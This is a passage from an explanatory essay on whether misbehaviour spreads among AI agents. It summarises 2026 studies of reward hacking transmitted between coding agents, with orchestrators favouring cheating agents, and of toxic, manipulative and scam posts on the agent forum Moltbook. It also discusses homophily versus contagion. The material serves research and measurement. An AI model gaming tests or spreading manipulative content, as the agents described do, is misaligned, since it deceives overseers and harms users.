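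A population can also become more dishonest without any copying. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes both routes. Cheating agents induced cheating in clean ones through shared code and memory, and orchestrators sometimes favoured cheating agents without cheating themselves. Such orchestrators give cheats a larger share of the work, much as owners do when they replace agents that earn less.

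These experiments make it likely that the board at OpenAI increased participation in the attack. They can't show by how much, because the response varied widely between models and tasks.

### The structure of Moltbook

Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, has a far larger population, and the ties between its agents are public. Researchers usually draw a tie from an agent that comments on a post to the agent that wrote it, as in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). Each tie runs in one direction, and some pairs of agents have ties in both directions.

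*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analyses the site's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. A few agents produced much of the activity. The average path between two agents was only 2.91 steps long, so a message could in principle have reached most of the network quickly. But agents returned only about one tie in five (reciprocity was 0.197), and 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply.

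*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) compared Moltbook with random networks in which every agent kept its number of ties, to test whether low reciprocity simply resulted from a few agents attracting most of the comments. Moltbook had fewer mutual ties than these networks and a more strongly modular structure. Attention was also extremely unequal. A study by Williams and Ferdinand, summarised in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026), likewise found much lower reciprocity on Moltbook than on Reddit and Bluesky, two sites used by people.

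Moltbook thus has hubs and communities, but few lasting two-way relationships in which agents could reward or punish each other. Because agents seldom reply to one another, reciprocity can do little to deter defection. The comment network also omits much of the spread of information, since an agent can read a post and act on it without commenting.

### Harmful conduct on Moltbook

Harmful content is common enough for its spread to be studied. *Form Without Function* (2026) classified 27.6 per cent of all posts and comments, or 688,418 items, as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Ten authors produced 20.5 per cent of these items. They received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, so an agent that copied whatever earned approval would have had reason to copy them.

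If harmful conduct spread from posts to commenting agents, toxic comments should be most common under toxic posts. Only 29.8 per cent of toxic comments were under toxic posts, and *Form Without Function* concludes that commenters bring in much of the harmful content themselves. But influence is still possible. All three harmful categories together made up 27.6 per cent of items, so toxic posts alone may have been rare enough for 29.8 per cent to exceed chance. Even a clear excess could come from the topic rather than influence, because political discussions had the highest share of toxic content.

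*Mind Viruses* (2026) looked for spread more directly by searching 700,000 posts for ones that urged other agents to pass a message on. A keyword search found about 35,000 candidates, which a language model then narrowed down. In every case, one agent or a few had written the vast majority of the posts. New posts stopped soon after those agents stopped posting, which would not happen if other agents were passing the message on. The paper reports that spread between agents "seems non-existent".

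The best evidence on the question comes from a rough keyword search with two gaps. The search finds requests for repetition but misses conduct that agents imitate without being asked. It also left out a spam campaign for a digital token that made up half of the original 1.4 million posts, so it doesn't show whether agents picked up that behaviour from each other.

Repeated messages on this site are, by themselves, weak evidence that agents imitate each other. Holtz found that 34.1 per cent of messages were exact copies of widely repeated templates, which could reflect imitation or the work of a few people with many accounts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that human operators write the files that set an agent's beliefs and posting rules, and that people got past the site's checks to run large spam campaigns. Two agents with the same owner may therefore post the same scam without ever having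 read each other's posts.

### Why similar neighbours are weak evidence

Suppose that owners have set up 100 of 1,000 agents to run scams, and that no agent ever changes its behaviour. All agents have the same number of mutual ties. The scammers gather in forums about money, and half of their neighbours are scammers too. The other half are honest agents. Scammers then make up only 5.6 per cent of the neighbours of the 900 honest agents. An observer who compared these percentages might well conclude that scamming was contagious.

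Homophily is the tendency of similar agents to form ties. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attraction, Not Adaptation* that Shalizi and Thomas proved observational data generally can't separate homophily from contagion. Li and colleagues found this kind of sorting on Moltbook, in 100 days of data on about 179,000 agents. In 12 of the 42 communities they examined closely, posts became significantly more alike over time, as they would if agents were adapting to one another, but long-standing agents did not change their language. Newcomers tended to choose communities whose language already resembled their own, and agents that fitted in stayed active for longer.

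Following the same agents over time helps separate peer influence from agents' tendency to connect with others like themselves. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) estimated the two effects separately in a network of language-model agents, looking at how masculine or feminine their language was. Agents first gathered with similar agents. Peer influence was close to zero early on, and a modest effect appeared between weeks 33 and 48. A study of harmful conduct that covered only a network's first few weeks could miss such a slow effect.

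Such estimates still depend on assumptions about factors the researchers could not measure, such as an owner rewriting several agents' instructions on the same day. A platform could avoid this problem by hiding randomly chosen posts from randomly chosen agents, then checking whether the agents that saw a scam were more likely to start one.
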